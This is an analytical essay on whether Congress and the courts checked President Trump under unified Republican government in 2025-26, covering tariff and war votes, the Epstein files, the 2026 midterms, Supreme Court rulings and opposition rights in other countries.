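The $9 billion in cancelled spending was mostly foreign aid, with $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. Cancelling it by law is a normal use of Congress's power over spending, so the vote is better evidence that Republicans agreed with Trump, or feared him, than that they gave up a power. Senators removed a $400 million cut to an HIV programme. But in 2018, also under unified government, the Senate had rejected a larger package of cancellations from Trump, with two Republicans voting no.

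The next episode is stronger evidence of acquiescence. In late August 2025 Trump announced he would withhold another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. A 1974 law lets a president freeze money for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel it. Trump made his request so late that the money would expire within the 45 days even if Congress refused. Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called this a violation of the law. Congress didn't pass anything to stop it, and the money lapsed at the end of September after the Supreme Court allowed him to keep withholding it.

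The tariff votes were weaker resistance than they appear. Trump had imposed the tariffs by declaring national emergencies, and a resolution to end an emergency needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The senators who voted for these resolutions knew he would veto them if the House ever passed them.

The House majority avoided voting on the tariffs for most of a year. The law gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution to end an emergency before members can force a vote. In March 2025 Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days. They later extended the rule, but on February 10, 2026, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension, 217 to 214. The House voted against the Canada tariffs the next day, but the 219 votes were far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.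 Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law didn't authorise tariffs.

The most revealing votes on war came after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Five Republican senators voted to take up a resolution barring further military action without Congress's approval. Trump said the five should never hold office again. Within a week, Josh Hawley and Todd Young changed sides after the administration assured them it had no troops in Venezuela and would consult Congress. Vice President JD Vance then cast the tie-breaking vote to set the resolution aside.

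They obtained those assurances, so the first vote had some effect. But an assurance binds a president much less than a law does. Seven weeks later the president began a war with Iran without authorisation, and in its first week both chambers voted down attempts to limit it.

Republican senators also seem to resist Trump less than they did in his first term. In March 2019, twelve of them voted to end the emergency he had declared to build a border wall with money Congress had refused him. Six of the twelve were still in the Senate in 2025, but only three of those six, Collins, Murkowski and Rand Paul, voted against the tariff emergencies. The other three may have liked the tariffs more than the wall's funding, though in both cases the emergency powers let a president bypass Congress on matters the Constitution assigns to it.

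### Where Republicans held out

Trump's clearest defeat was over the Justice Department's Epstein files. After the committee subpoena of August 2025, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sought a law to force the department to release the files. The Speaker did not want a vote, so they used a discharge petition, which Democratic leaders had refused to use for Roosevelt.

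They reached the required 218 signatures on November 12, from 214 Democrats and four Republicans. Trump had pressed those Republicans to withdraw their names. Four days later, with a vote certain, he told his party to support the bill. The House passed it 427 to 1 on November 18, the Senate agreed without a roll call, and Trump signed it the next day. The department missed the 30-day deadline for releasing everything and published its largest batch, more than three million pages, at the end of January 2026.

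Senate Republicans also refused to abolish the filibuster. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, Trump demanded that they do so and reopen the government without Democratic votes. John Thune, the majority leader, answered that there weren't enough votes to abolish it. The shutdown ended after 43 days, after eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with the Republicans.

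The other procedure was the "blue slip", a custom under which the Judiciary Committee does not advance a nominee for district judge or federal prosecutor unless both senators from the nominee's state agree. Trump attacked it in July 2025 because it let Democrats block his choices in their states, but Charles Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, kept it. Republicans did help Trump with other nominees that autumn by changing Senate practice so that one vote could confirm a large group. They confirmed 107 together on October 7.

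In June 2026 Republicans in Congress dropped money for the White House ballroom Trump wanted, and the administration retreated on an "anti-weaponization" fund. Trump uses "weaponization" to mean investigations and prosecutions of himself and his supporters. Both disputes involved Congress's power over spending, but they also came five months before an election in which neither project was likely to help Republicans.

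### Why they resisted

Resistance from the president's own party supports Madison's account over the party account only when it is meant to protect Congress's own powers. Most of these cases have another explanation that is at least as good.

Voters at home explain much of this resistance. In 2024 only three House Republicans won districts that Trump lost, and two of them, Don Bacon and Brian Fitzpatrick, were among the six who voted against the Canada tariffs. Collins represented Maine, which Trump had lost three times and which trades heavily with Canada. Many Republican voters wanted the Epstein files released, so a member could defy Trump on that and still please his own voters.

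A president who can't run again, and whose approval is falling, has less to offer members and less to threaten them with. This should produce more defections as his term goes on, but in the Senate's 2025 tariff votes, four Republicans defected in April and four or five in October. A member's decision to leave Congress may matter more. Mitch McConnell, Thom Tillis and Bacon had all decided not to run again when they cast some of their votes against him.

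The four defectors' signatures were enough to force a House vote on the files because the Republican majority was so small. Similarly, a single Democratic senator could block a bill in the evenly divided Senate of 2021. That year, Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan for social and climate spending collapsed in a fight within his own party, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). A narrow majority lets a few defectors change the outcome, but it doesn't give them a motive to defect.

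Massie and Paul belong to a small libertarian faction that dislikes tariffs, foreign wars and emergency powers under presidents of either party. Paul opposed Trump in nine of the ten Senate votes in the table. The exception was the vote to cancel spending, which a libertarian would naturally favour. Paul's policy views predict all ten votes, though his opposition could also be called loyalty to Congress, since he often argues from the Constitution.

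The filibuster and the blue slip are the best evidence for Madison. In both cases, Republicans refused a demand from a president of their own party and kept a power of the Senate or its members. The blue slip also avoids the free-rider problem that weakens institutional ambition elsewhere, because a senator who keeps it keeps a personal veto over the judges in his or her own state. This personal stake is close to what Madison meant by connecting a man's interest with the rights of his place.

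Still, a party that expects to lose its majority has good reason to protect the minority's tools, whatever it thinks of the Senate. Thune's members could expect to need the filibuster against a future Democratic majority, and within fourteen months they did. Party interest and loyalty to the Senate can't be separated here. It is also telling that Republicans defended the Senate's internal rules much more firmly than its powers over war and money.

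Collins's objection to the withheld aid fits Madison's theory better than most. She chaired the committee whose decisions Trump was ignoring, so she was defending her own position as well as Congress's. But one member's ambition to defend Congress's power does little if her colleagues don't share it, and Collins could not get Congress to act.

### The elections of November 2026

Voters ended unified government on November 3, 2026. By early December, Democrats had won 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). The other three depended on a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026) calls this the party's best House result since 1990. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, including those of two independents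 who caucus with them, and Republicans will have 44. Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and Trump will remain president for two more years.

The results offered little reward to Republicans who had kept some distance from Trump. Collins lost her seat in Maine, as Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reports. In Texas, Trump had backed Ken Paxton over the incumbent senator, John Cornyn, and Paxton then lost the general election. New America had argued that the president defines his party's brand, and that members rise and fall with it whatever they do themselves. Two races can't establish that, but other Republicans may conclude that they could lose a primary by opposing Trump or a general election by supporting him.

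If the party account is right, Congress should start checking Trump much harder in 2027, although its constitutional powers will be the same as in 2026. Democrats have already promised subpoenas and investigations, including into how Trump and his family have grown richer since he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. If oversight's share of House committee letters in 2027–28 were no higher than under unified government in 2021–22, that would be strong evidence against the party account.

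Trump's nominees should also become harder to confirm. Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* gives any Supreme Court vacancy as an example, and also expects Democrats to have more leverage over government funding and tariffs. Democrats would still struggle to pass new laws. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) expects Trump to veto bills that lack support from both parties and to keep acting through executive orders. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

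Elinson's argument adds a complication because the new majority has its own factions. The Democratic Socialists of America backed at least five of its incoming members, who will sit alongside moderates from states Trump carried. With 259 seats, the leadership can lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill in the House. That margin should be plenty for subpoenas and spending limits, on which nearly all Democrats agree. Impeachment is more likely to divide them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, has not ruled it out, while the centrist Tom Suozzi wants House Democrats to spend three-quarters of their time on the cost of living.

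Democrats will again have both partisan and institutional reasons to investigate the president, so a surge of investigations wouldn't show whether anyone in Congress cares about its powers. Republican votes will be more informative. Democrats can now bring resolutions on tariffs and war to the floor themselves, and Republicans will have to vote on them under a president who cannot run again and has just led them to a heavy defeat. If the number who break with him stays at five or six, even a weakened president has a strong hold on his party. If it rises sharply, the party account could still explain the increase by the members' concern for their own next elections, unless they also support the same limits on the next Republican president while he is popular.

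## Do courts make up for a compliant Congress?

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs that Congress had failed to stop. Levinson and Pildes doubted that courts could reliably substitute for a Congress that won't check a president of its own party, even though federal judges serve for life and don't need a party's nomination to keep their jobs. Their reason, as quoted by NYU Law, was that courts are freest to resist the other branches when the country least needs them to.

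Most ways of punishing the Supreme Court, such as adding or removing seats or stopping it from hearing certain kinds of cases, require a statute. Under divided government, the party that likes the Court's rulings can usually block such a statute, and *Judicial Supremacy and Partisan Conflict* (2016) argues that this ability to block legislation protects the rulings. A party that holds the presidency and both chambers has a much better chance of passing one, and its senators can confirm new justices who will rule differently. Yet Congress also does least to restrain the president when one party controls both branches.

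### Reconstruction and the New Deal

Levinson and Pildes's older example comes from Reconstruction, when the army governed most of the defeated southern states. In 1867 it arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles attacking military rule. He appealed to the Supreme Court under a new statute on habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging one's detention. The justices heard his case in March 1868, and Republicans feared they would strike down military rule. Before the Court ruled, Congress repealed the part of the statute that allowed the appeal. The Court put off its decision, and in 1869 it unanimously dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

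But this was not unified government. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the repeal, and Republicans overrode him because they held more than three-quarters of the seats in both chambers. So *Ex parte McCardle* is better evidence of what a huge majority can do to a court than of the effects of one-party control.

A clearer example came under Ulysses Grant, whose party also held Congress. In February 1870 the Court ruled that Congress could not make creditors accept paper money for debts that predated the money. Grant nominated two justices the same day. One filled a seat that Republicans had created in 1869, a month after Grant took office. In May 1871 the two new justices joined the earlier dissenters to reverse the ruling, 5 to 4.

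The New Deal example is harder to interpret. After the 1936 election, Democrats held 334 of 435 House seats as well as their 75 in the Senate, about 77% of each chamber. In Levinson and Pildes's view, the justices who began upholding New Deal laws the following spring were giving way to this dominant coalition. But Roosevelt's own party defeated his plan to enlarge the Court. The justices had also privately voted to uphold the minimum wage law in December 1936, before he announced the plan, so it could not have influenced that vote, though the election may have.

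Appointments eventually gave Roosevelt the sympathetic majority that his court-packing plan would have. He had no vacancy to fill in his first term, but by July 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices.

### How quickly appointments change the Court

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in a 1957 article, *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, that the Court's majority seldom disagrees for long with the coalition that governs the country. A new justice had joined about every 22 months, so a president could expect about two appointments in a four-year term. The Court could delay a policy the coalition cared about, as it did during the New Deal, but could rarely block it permanently.

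The Court does sometimes rule against Congress. In a history discussed by Sanford Levinson (2020), who did not co-write "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", Keith Whittington counts 345 cases (about one in four) in which the Court struck down or narrowed a federal law on constitutional grounds and 963 in which it upheld one. Dahl's theory allows for many of the rulings against Congress, since the coalition that passed an old law may have lost power long before the Court rules on it.

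Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. From December 1975 to June 2022, fifteen new justices joined the Court, or one every 37 months. At that rate, a president appoints about 1.3 justices in a four-year term, and fewer than one in two years of unified government. The Court can now disagree with the governing party for longer than Dahl expected, or remain aligned with a party that has since lost.

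The House has no vote on appointments, so the relevant majority is the Senate's. The table counts formal nominations to the Supreme Court from 1900 to 2022. A nominee whose name the president resubmitted before the Senate voted is counted once.

| Senate majority | Nominations | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's party | 55 | 51 | 93% |
| Opposing party | 16 | 12 | 75% |

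Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the difference was larger in some earlier periods. John Tyler, whose own party had expelled him, nominated five people to the Court in 1844 and 1845, and the Senate confirmed one. The 75% figure also doesn't reflect the compromises presidents made to get their nominees confirmed. Facing Democratic Senates, Gerald Ford chose John Paul Stevens and Ronald Reagan chose Anthony Kennedy. No senator voted against either, and both later disappointed conservatives. The last nominee confirmed by a Senate under the opposing party's control was Clarence Thomas in 1991, although only one, Merrick Garland in 2016, has come before such a Senate since then.

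### Jackson's three categories

Even a court with nothing to fear needs a rule for deciding when a president has gone too far. The most influential one comes from Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the 1952 case on Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own powers plus all those Congress can delegate. He loses only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
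2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than abstract law.
3. If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

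No statute authorised Truman's seizure, which ruled out the first category. Congress had refused in 1947 to give presidents the power to make such seizures, so Jackson placed this one in the third category. He found no exclusive presidential power that would justify it.

This test makes sense if Congress's approval means that a rival institution examined the president's claim and accepted it. Under unified government, approval may only mean that the president's party agrees with its leader. A friendly Congress also tends to pass fewer laws against him, leaving more of his actions in the second category. Judges sometimes count Congress's silence in his favour. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld a presidential settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated similar agreements.

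Levinson and Pildes's modern example is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The U.S. military jailed Yaser Hamdi, a U.S. citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge. A 1971 statute forbids detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress. As that act, the Bush administration cited the authorisation for the use of military force that Congress passed a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The authorisation allowed "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible but did not mention detention.

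Five justices found that this was enough, because armies at war normally detain enemy fighters. That put Hamdi's detention in Jackson's first category. Four of the five also held that he must have a fair chance to dispute the facts before a neutral decision-maker, and David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined them on that point, forming a majority. Souter and Ginsburg would have required clear authorisation from Congress to detain citizens. Souter thought the branch responsible for security should not be the one to balance security against liberty.

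*Hamdi* shows how little Congress may need to write for judges to find approval. But Democrats controlled the Senate when Congress passed the authorisation, and only one member of either chamber voted no. Party control mattered more afterwards. Republicans held both chambers from January 2003 and passed no law on when the president could detain citizens, so the justices had to work from a broad sentence written within a week of the September 11 attacks.

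### Reading statutes more narrowly

Levinson and Pildes suggested a default rule under which courts would read ambiguous statutes as giving the president less authority under unified government than under divided government. If the governing party wants him to have the power, it can pass a clearer law, and its members will have to vote for it publicly.

An example with invented numbers shows why judges might read a statute differently under unified and divided government. Suppose a statute on presidential power has a narrow and a broad reading, each equally likely to be the one Congress wanted. Under unified government, Congress would correct an overly narrow reading 60% of the time, because the president and his party both want the power, but an overly broad one only 5% of the time. The narrow reading then has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of producing a lasting mistake, and the broad reading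 has a 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% chance. If a divided government would correct either mistake 10% of the time, both readings have a 45% chance, and the judge has no reason to prefer one.

The 60% is probably too high, because most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. But Congress acted quickly after the Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the military commissions Bush had created to try detainees violated existing law. The ruling came in June 2006, the month Levinson and Pildes's article appeared, and by October the Republican Congress had authorised new commissions, with some Democratic votes. The same act barred courts from hearing habeas petitions from foreign detainees, which was close to what Congress had done to McCardle. In June 2008, with Democrats controlling Congress, the Court struck down that bar, and this time Congress did not retaliate.

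A serious objection to the default rule is that judges would have to decide whether to apply it based on who controlled government when the statute was enacted or when the court rules. Government was divided when Congress authorised force in 2001 and unified when the Court interpreted that authorisation in *Hamdi*. If judges use the date of the ruling, a statute's meaning can change after an election, perhaps between a trial and its appeal. Using the date of enactment avoids that problem but does nothing about a president who stretches an old statute while his party controls Congress.

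Judges would also have to decide what counts as unified government. Formal party control in 1937 would have been a poor guide to how freely Roosevelt could get what he wanted. Judges could measure party cohesion instead, but it would be odd for a ruling to depend on how often senators vote together. A judge who cited the president's party as a reason for ruling against him would also invite accusations of partisanship when that party could most easily punish the court.

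Another objection is that voters who give one party the whole government may want it to act, and a judge who reads its statutes narrowly makes that harder.

The Court already has a narrowing rule that doesn't mention party. Under the *major questions doctrine*, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before reading a statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Court used it in 2022 against a climate rule under a unified Democratic government, and three justices relied on it in 2026 against tariffs under a unified Republican one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," Reason (2026) reported. The doctrine avoids the problem of dates and classification, but it is just as strict under divided government, when Congress is less able to pass the law the Court demands.

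### Tariffs and agency heads, 2025–26

Republican control since January 2025 has provided two prominent tests of the paradox. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, importers challenged tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The administration relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes Roberts's description of them as two words separated by 16 others. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the two words did not authorise tariffs.

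In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold Trump's firing of both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A 1914 statute let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired the two in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities, which left two Republicans, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision protecting such commissioners.

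The table combines the votes listed in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

| Appointed by | Justices | Tariffs | Removal of commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Thomas | for Trump | for Trump |
| George W. Bush | Roberts, Alito | Roberts against, Alito for | both for |
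| Barack Obama | Sotomayor, Kagan | both against | both against |
| Donald Trump | Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Gorsuch and Barrett against, Kavanaugh for | all three for |
| Joe Biden | Jackson | against | against |

During Trump's first term, New America doubted that the conservative justices he was appointing would ever challenge him. Two of the three later helped defeat his tariffs, one of his central policies, while his party held Congress. Under Jackson's scheme, Republicans' reluctance to vote on the tariffs might have helped Trump, but the majority treated the lack of authorisation from Congress as enough to decide the case.

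The ruling counts against a simple version of the paradox, in which courts give way whenever one party controls the government. It is a weaker test of the argument about retaliation, because the justices had little reason to expect that Congress would shrink their jurisdiction or add seats. Republicans had refused to abolish the filibuster, and they held only 53% of the Senate and about 51% of the House. In 1868 and 1937, the majority party held more than three-quarters of each chamber.

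Fear doesn't explain *Slaughter* well either. The conservative justices had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* for years, and in 2021 a similar ruling let Biden fire the head of the agency that oversees the housing lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The justices split exactly by the party of the president who appointed them, though that probably reflects a long disagreement about presidential power more than loyalty to Trump.

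*Slaughter* is also likely to last longer than the tariff ruling. A future Congress can grant tariff powers by statute, but it cannot restore the commissioners' protection that way because the Court held that the Constitution forbids it. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives power to independent commissions more often under divided government, so the ruling weakens a tool that Congress uses mainly against presidents of the other party.

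*Humphrey's Executor* itself counts against the paradox, since all nine justices ruled against Roosevelt in 1935, when his party had large majorities in both chambers. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board for now. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the Court found that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. The Court has only three Democratic appointees, so at least two Republican appointees must have voted for her.

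### The lower courts

Trump lost far more often in the trial courts. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) counted 274 cases on his 2025 executive orders that had reached a clear outcome. Judges had blocked the order or a related action, at least in part, in 232 of them. Appointees of both parties usually ruled against the orders, Democratic appointees about 88% of the time and Republican appointees about 77%.

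In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2026) separated Trump's judicial appointees from those of other Republican presidents. From a public litigation tracker, he took every case that challenged the administration's immigration policies between January 20 and August 24, 2025, and recorded how each judge voted on whether to block the policy. The table shows how often the judges sided with the government.

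| Appointed by | Supreme Court | Lower courts |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 17% | 21% |
| Republicans other than Trump | 78% | 29% |
| Trump | 67% | 58% |

In the lower courts, judges appointed by Republican presidents other than Trump voted much like Democratic appointees. Trump's appointees sided with the government twice as often, but they cast only 19 votes and the other Republican appointees only 21, so the difference between these two groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

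Klerman found that Trump appointees aged 55 or younger supported the government in 8 of 10 votes, and older ones in 3 of 9. He thinks the younger judges may be trying to win promotion, since presidents seldom promote anyone older. Madison expected judges with life tenure to stop depending on whoever appointed them, but hope of promotion could keep them dependent. The statistical significance of the age gap depends on the test, however. Klerman reports a *p* value of 0.04, while Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.07. Earlier research found an age gap in gun cases but not in religion cases.

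ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026) reports a *New York Times* count of more than 500 appeals court orders from January 20 to the end of 2025. Trump's appellate appointees voted to let his policies take effect 133 times and against them 12 times, a higher rate of support than among other Republican presidents' appellate appointees. Appeals courts mostly assign judges to panels at random, so the difference is hard to attribute to the cases each group heard.

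Higher courts can lift a trial judge's order within days. In 2025, the Supreme Court made at least 24 emergency rulings on the Trump administration's actions, not counting its June decision limiting nationwide injunctions, and SCOTUSblog counts 20 in the administration's favour. The administration chose which defeats to appeal, so its success rate exaggerates how much the justices agreed with it overall. These rulings apply only while a case continues, but they can settle the matter in practice, as happened with the foreign aid Trump withheld in 2025.

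## Should checks under one-party control be rebuilt, and how?

Some political scientists think the checks don't need rebuilding, because American voters know whom to blame only under unified government. A committee of the American Political Science Association, chaired by Schattschneider, made this case in 1950 in *Toward a More Responsible Two-Party System*. Both parties were still loose coalitions, and voters had trouble telling them apart. The committee wanted each party to offer a distinct programme, and the winner to "furnish a general kind of direction over the government as a whole". If the programme failed, voters would know which party to remove.

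Lloyd Cutler, Jimmy Carter's White House counsel, complained in 1980 that an American president could not "form a government." His examples included an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that Carter could not get through a Democratic Senate. James Sundquist of the Brookings Institution argued in 1988 that the separate branches needed a party to make them work together, and that nobody had a theory of how the country could be governed well without that party link. Both men considered having voters choose a president and a member of Congress on a single ticket, which would make divided government rare.

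The parties have since become much more like the ones the committee wanted. Kirkpatrick (1971) borrowed the committee's title for an article, *Toward A More Responsible Two-Party System*, and asked in it whether the committee's work was pseudo-science. Kirkpatrick observed that the committee had defined a healthy party system before recommending how to achieve one. The committee worried most about governments that could not act, so its work is less useful to anyone concerned about a government that acts unlawfully.

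Voters can also blame the president's party at the next election, but that check is slow. In November 2026, as the theory predicts, they took both chambers away from the Republicans. By then the foreign aid that Donald Trump withheld in 2025 had been gone for thirteen months. He also stayed in office, and he can't run again. Voters can punish only what they know about, and under unified government the president's party runs the committees that would inform them.

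Members of Congress do think ahead. Republicans dropped the money for the White House ballroom five months before the election, probably because they expected voters to notice. But party accountability gives an individual member little reason to object, because voters who judge members only by their party don't reward dissent. Susan Collins called withholding the aid illegal and lost her seat along with Republicans who had said nothing.

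In *The New Separation of Powers*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2000) advised other countries against copying the American presidency. He preferred "constrained parliamentarianism", the system of Germany and Japan among others, in which a cabinet governs as long as the elected chamber supports it, and a constitutional court and other independent bodies limit both. He accepted that one party or coalition would run the legislature and the executive together, so he didn't rely on either to check the other. Americans are unlikely to give up the presidency, but they could give more power to the opposition or to independent officials, or try to change the parties themselves.

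### Powers for the losing party

*Opposition rights* are powers that a minority party can use without the majority's consent. Pildes favoured this remedy in 2006 because it relies on the other party's wish to embarrass the president, which is easy to find in any Congress. In *Government in Opposition* (2009), Fontana distinguishes protecting a losing party, for example by letting it speak and run again, from giving it some of the "winners' powers" to govern. He thinks sharing these powers would restrain the winners and keep the losers ready for office. He also discusses the dangers of stalemate and of what he calls the Weimar problem, where the losing party may want to destroy democracy.

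Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag, its lower house, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. By statute, a quarter of the committee's members can then insist on particular evidence. The Christian Democrats used the constitutional right in 2004 to force an inquiry into lax visa rules, and the foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, had to testify on live television the next spring. The majority cannot abolish that right without amending the constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

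The opposition can't use its right to demand an inquiry when it holds less than a quarter of the seats. After Germany's 2013 election, the two largest parties governed together, and the opposition held only 127 of 631 seats, about 20%. The Bundestag temporarily let 120 members demand an inquiry, but the constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the Bundestag had no duty to do so. In the Bundestag elected in 2025, the Greens and the Left won 149 seats, nine short of a quarter. They can force an inquiry only with the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany, which is close to the problem Fontana described. A one-quarter rule in the U.S. House would take 109 members. Every recent minority has had far more than that, but in 1937 only 101 members weren't Democrats.

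In France, 60 members of either chamber (about 10% of the National Assembly or 17% of the Senate) can send a law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. Until 1974 only the president, the prime minister and the heads of the two chambers could do this, and they referred nine ordinary laws in about fifteen years. Since then the opposition has referred most important laws. In January 1982 the Council blocked the new Socialist government's nationalisation law until it offered shareholders better compensation. The procedure does not restrain a president who acts without a new law. Politicians also appoint the Council's members, so a party that keeps winning will eventually have chosen most of them.

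The United States could not easily copy the French rule, because federal courts decide only disputes in which someone has suffered a concrete injury. For this reason, the Supreme Court in 1997 dismissed a challenge that six members of Congress had brought against the Line Item Veto Act.

The minority party in the US Congress does have some investigative powers. Rapallo (2026) lists them in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, drawing on more than twenty years as a congressional investigator. The table shows some of the main ones.

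| Power | Who can use it | What has limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate | Any member, with higher priority for a committee's senior minority member | Agencies can refuse to cooperate |
| "Seven-member rule": demand information from an agency | Seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart | Executive refusals since 2017; a House order of 2023 |
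| Resolution of inquiry: ask the House to demand information | Any House member | The House stopped the clock in April 2025 |
| Motion to subpoena at a hearing | Any member of a House committee | Needs a majority of those voting |
| Unannounced visit to an immigration detention site | Any member | A seven-day notice rule, which a court has stayed |

The GAO, Congress's audit office, gives requests from senior minority members the same priority as requests from chairmen, so the minority gets trained investigators without winning a vote. In 2002 a federal judge threw out the GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, partly because Congress had not approved the suit. Congress responded in 2017 with a law confirming that the GAO can sue, which the Senate passed 99 to 0. The office hasn't needed to sue since, and Rapallo thinks the threat of a suit helps it bargain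 with agencies.

In 2025 House Republicans tried to cut the GAO's budget from $812 million to $415 million. A Senate committee with a Republican majority rejected the cut 26 to 1, and Congress kept the office's funding. This is a small piece of evidence for Madison's view, since those Republicans protected an office that investigates their own president when Democrats request it.

The seven-member rule is stronger on paper. A 1928 law says an agency "shall submit" any information the seven members request on a matter within their committee's jurisdiction. The House committee has 21 Democrats and the Senate committee has seven, so neither group needs Republican support to make a request, as Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* points out. Agencies have often complied. In January 2017, for example, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings,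 handed over records about Trump's lease on a government-owned hotel in Washington.

After he took office, the agency refused further requests about the lease. House Democrats sued, and in 2020 an appeals court held that they could. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the Biden administration then produced nearly all the records, the Democrats dropped the suit, and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling. After seven years, the legal question remained unsettled. In 2023 a new Republican majority in the House ordered that the committee's chairman be one of the seven, and it renewed the order in 2025. Just Security doubts that one chamber can change an agency's duty under a statute this way, but the House could discipline a member who ignored the order.

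There is a reasonable argument against letting seven members sue. According to Courthouse News, a bipartisan legal group representing the House warned in 2004 that letting small groups go to court without the consent of the House or its leaders could "severely harm" Congress's ability to get information. A badly chosen case could set a precedent that binds every later Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening Bipartisan Oversight by Expanding the Rule of Seven Statute* suggests extending the right to groups on every committee, provided that members of both parties sign. That condition would prevent most harassment, but it would also require a signature from someone in the president's party, which members avoid giving under unified government. Meeting it would still be much easier than winning a committee vote.

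House committees used to have fourteen legislative days to act on a resolution of inquiry or risk a floor vote. Democrats introduced several of these resolutions in early 2025, including some about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of a group chat to discuss military strikes. On April 29 the House declared that the next five months would not count as legislative days for this purpose, and it later extended the freeze through the rest of the Congress. Republicans had already suspended the count for tariff votes, and Democrats had done something similar to Republican resolutions under Joe Biden. The loss is modest, because when the House has approved a resolution of inquiry, it has received the information it requested only about 30% of the time.

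Courts have done more for members of Congress who want to visit detention sites. Since 2019 Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its funds to keep members out or make them give notice. In June 2025 the department began requiring seven days' notice anyway, and a judge stayed the policy. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reissued it in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Democracy Forward, a legal group that represents the members, reports that the court ruled for them again in February and March. The case was still pending in the spring.

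Rapallo disputes the theory that majorities will preserve minority rights because they expect to need them one day, finding that each recent majority has cut them further. The filibuster survived Trump's attacks in 2025, but senators in the majority also use it, whereas a right of inquiry helps only the minority. Germany's minority right of inquiry has probably lasted because it doesn't depend on the majority's goodwill. The nearest American equivalent would be a statute that sets a short deadline and expressly lets members sue, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a suit is allowed.

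Opposition rights of this kind should do little to worsen deadlock under divided government. An inquiry can't block a bill or a budget. If the president's opponents hold a chamber, they already have its subpoena power. The minority is then the president's own party, which has little wish to investigate him. The French referral could delay laws, but the Constitutional Council must rule within a month.

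This also means that a House majority gives up little by restoring the rights during divided government. The order about the chairman's signature expires with the current Congress unless the House adopts it again. Democrats can drop it in January 2027 and lose almost nothing, since the Republicans who would gain the power won't be eager to use it against Trump. But Democrats may keep the order because Republicans would want to use the power after a Democrat won the presidency.

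### Officials whom neither party can easily remove

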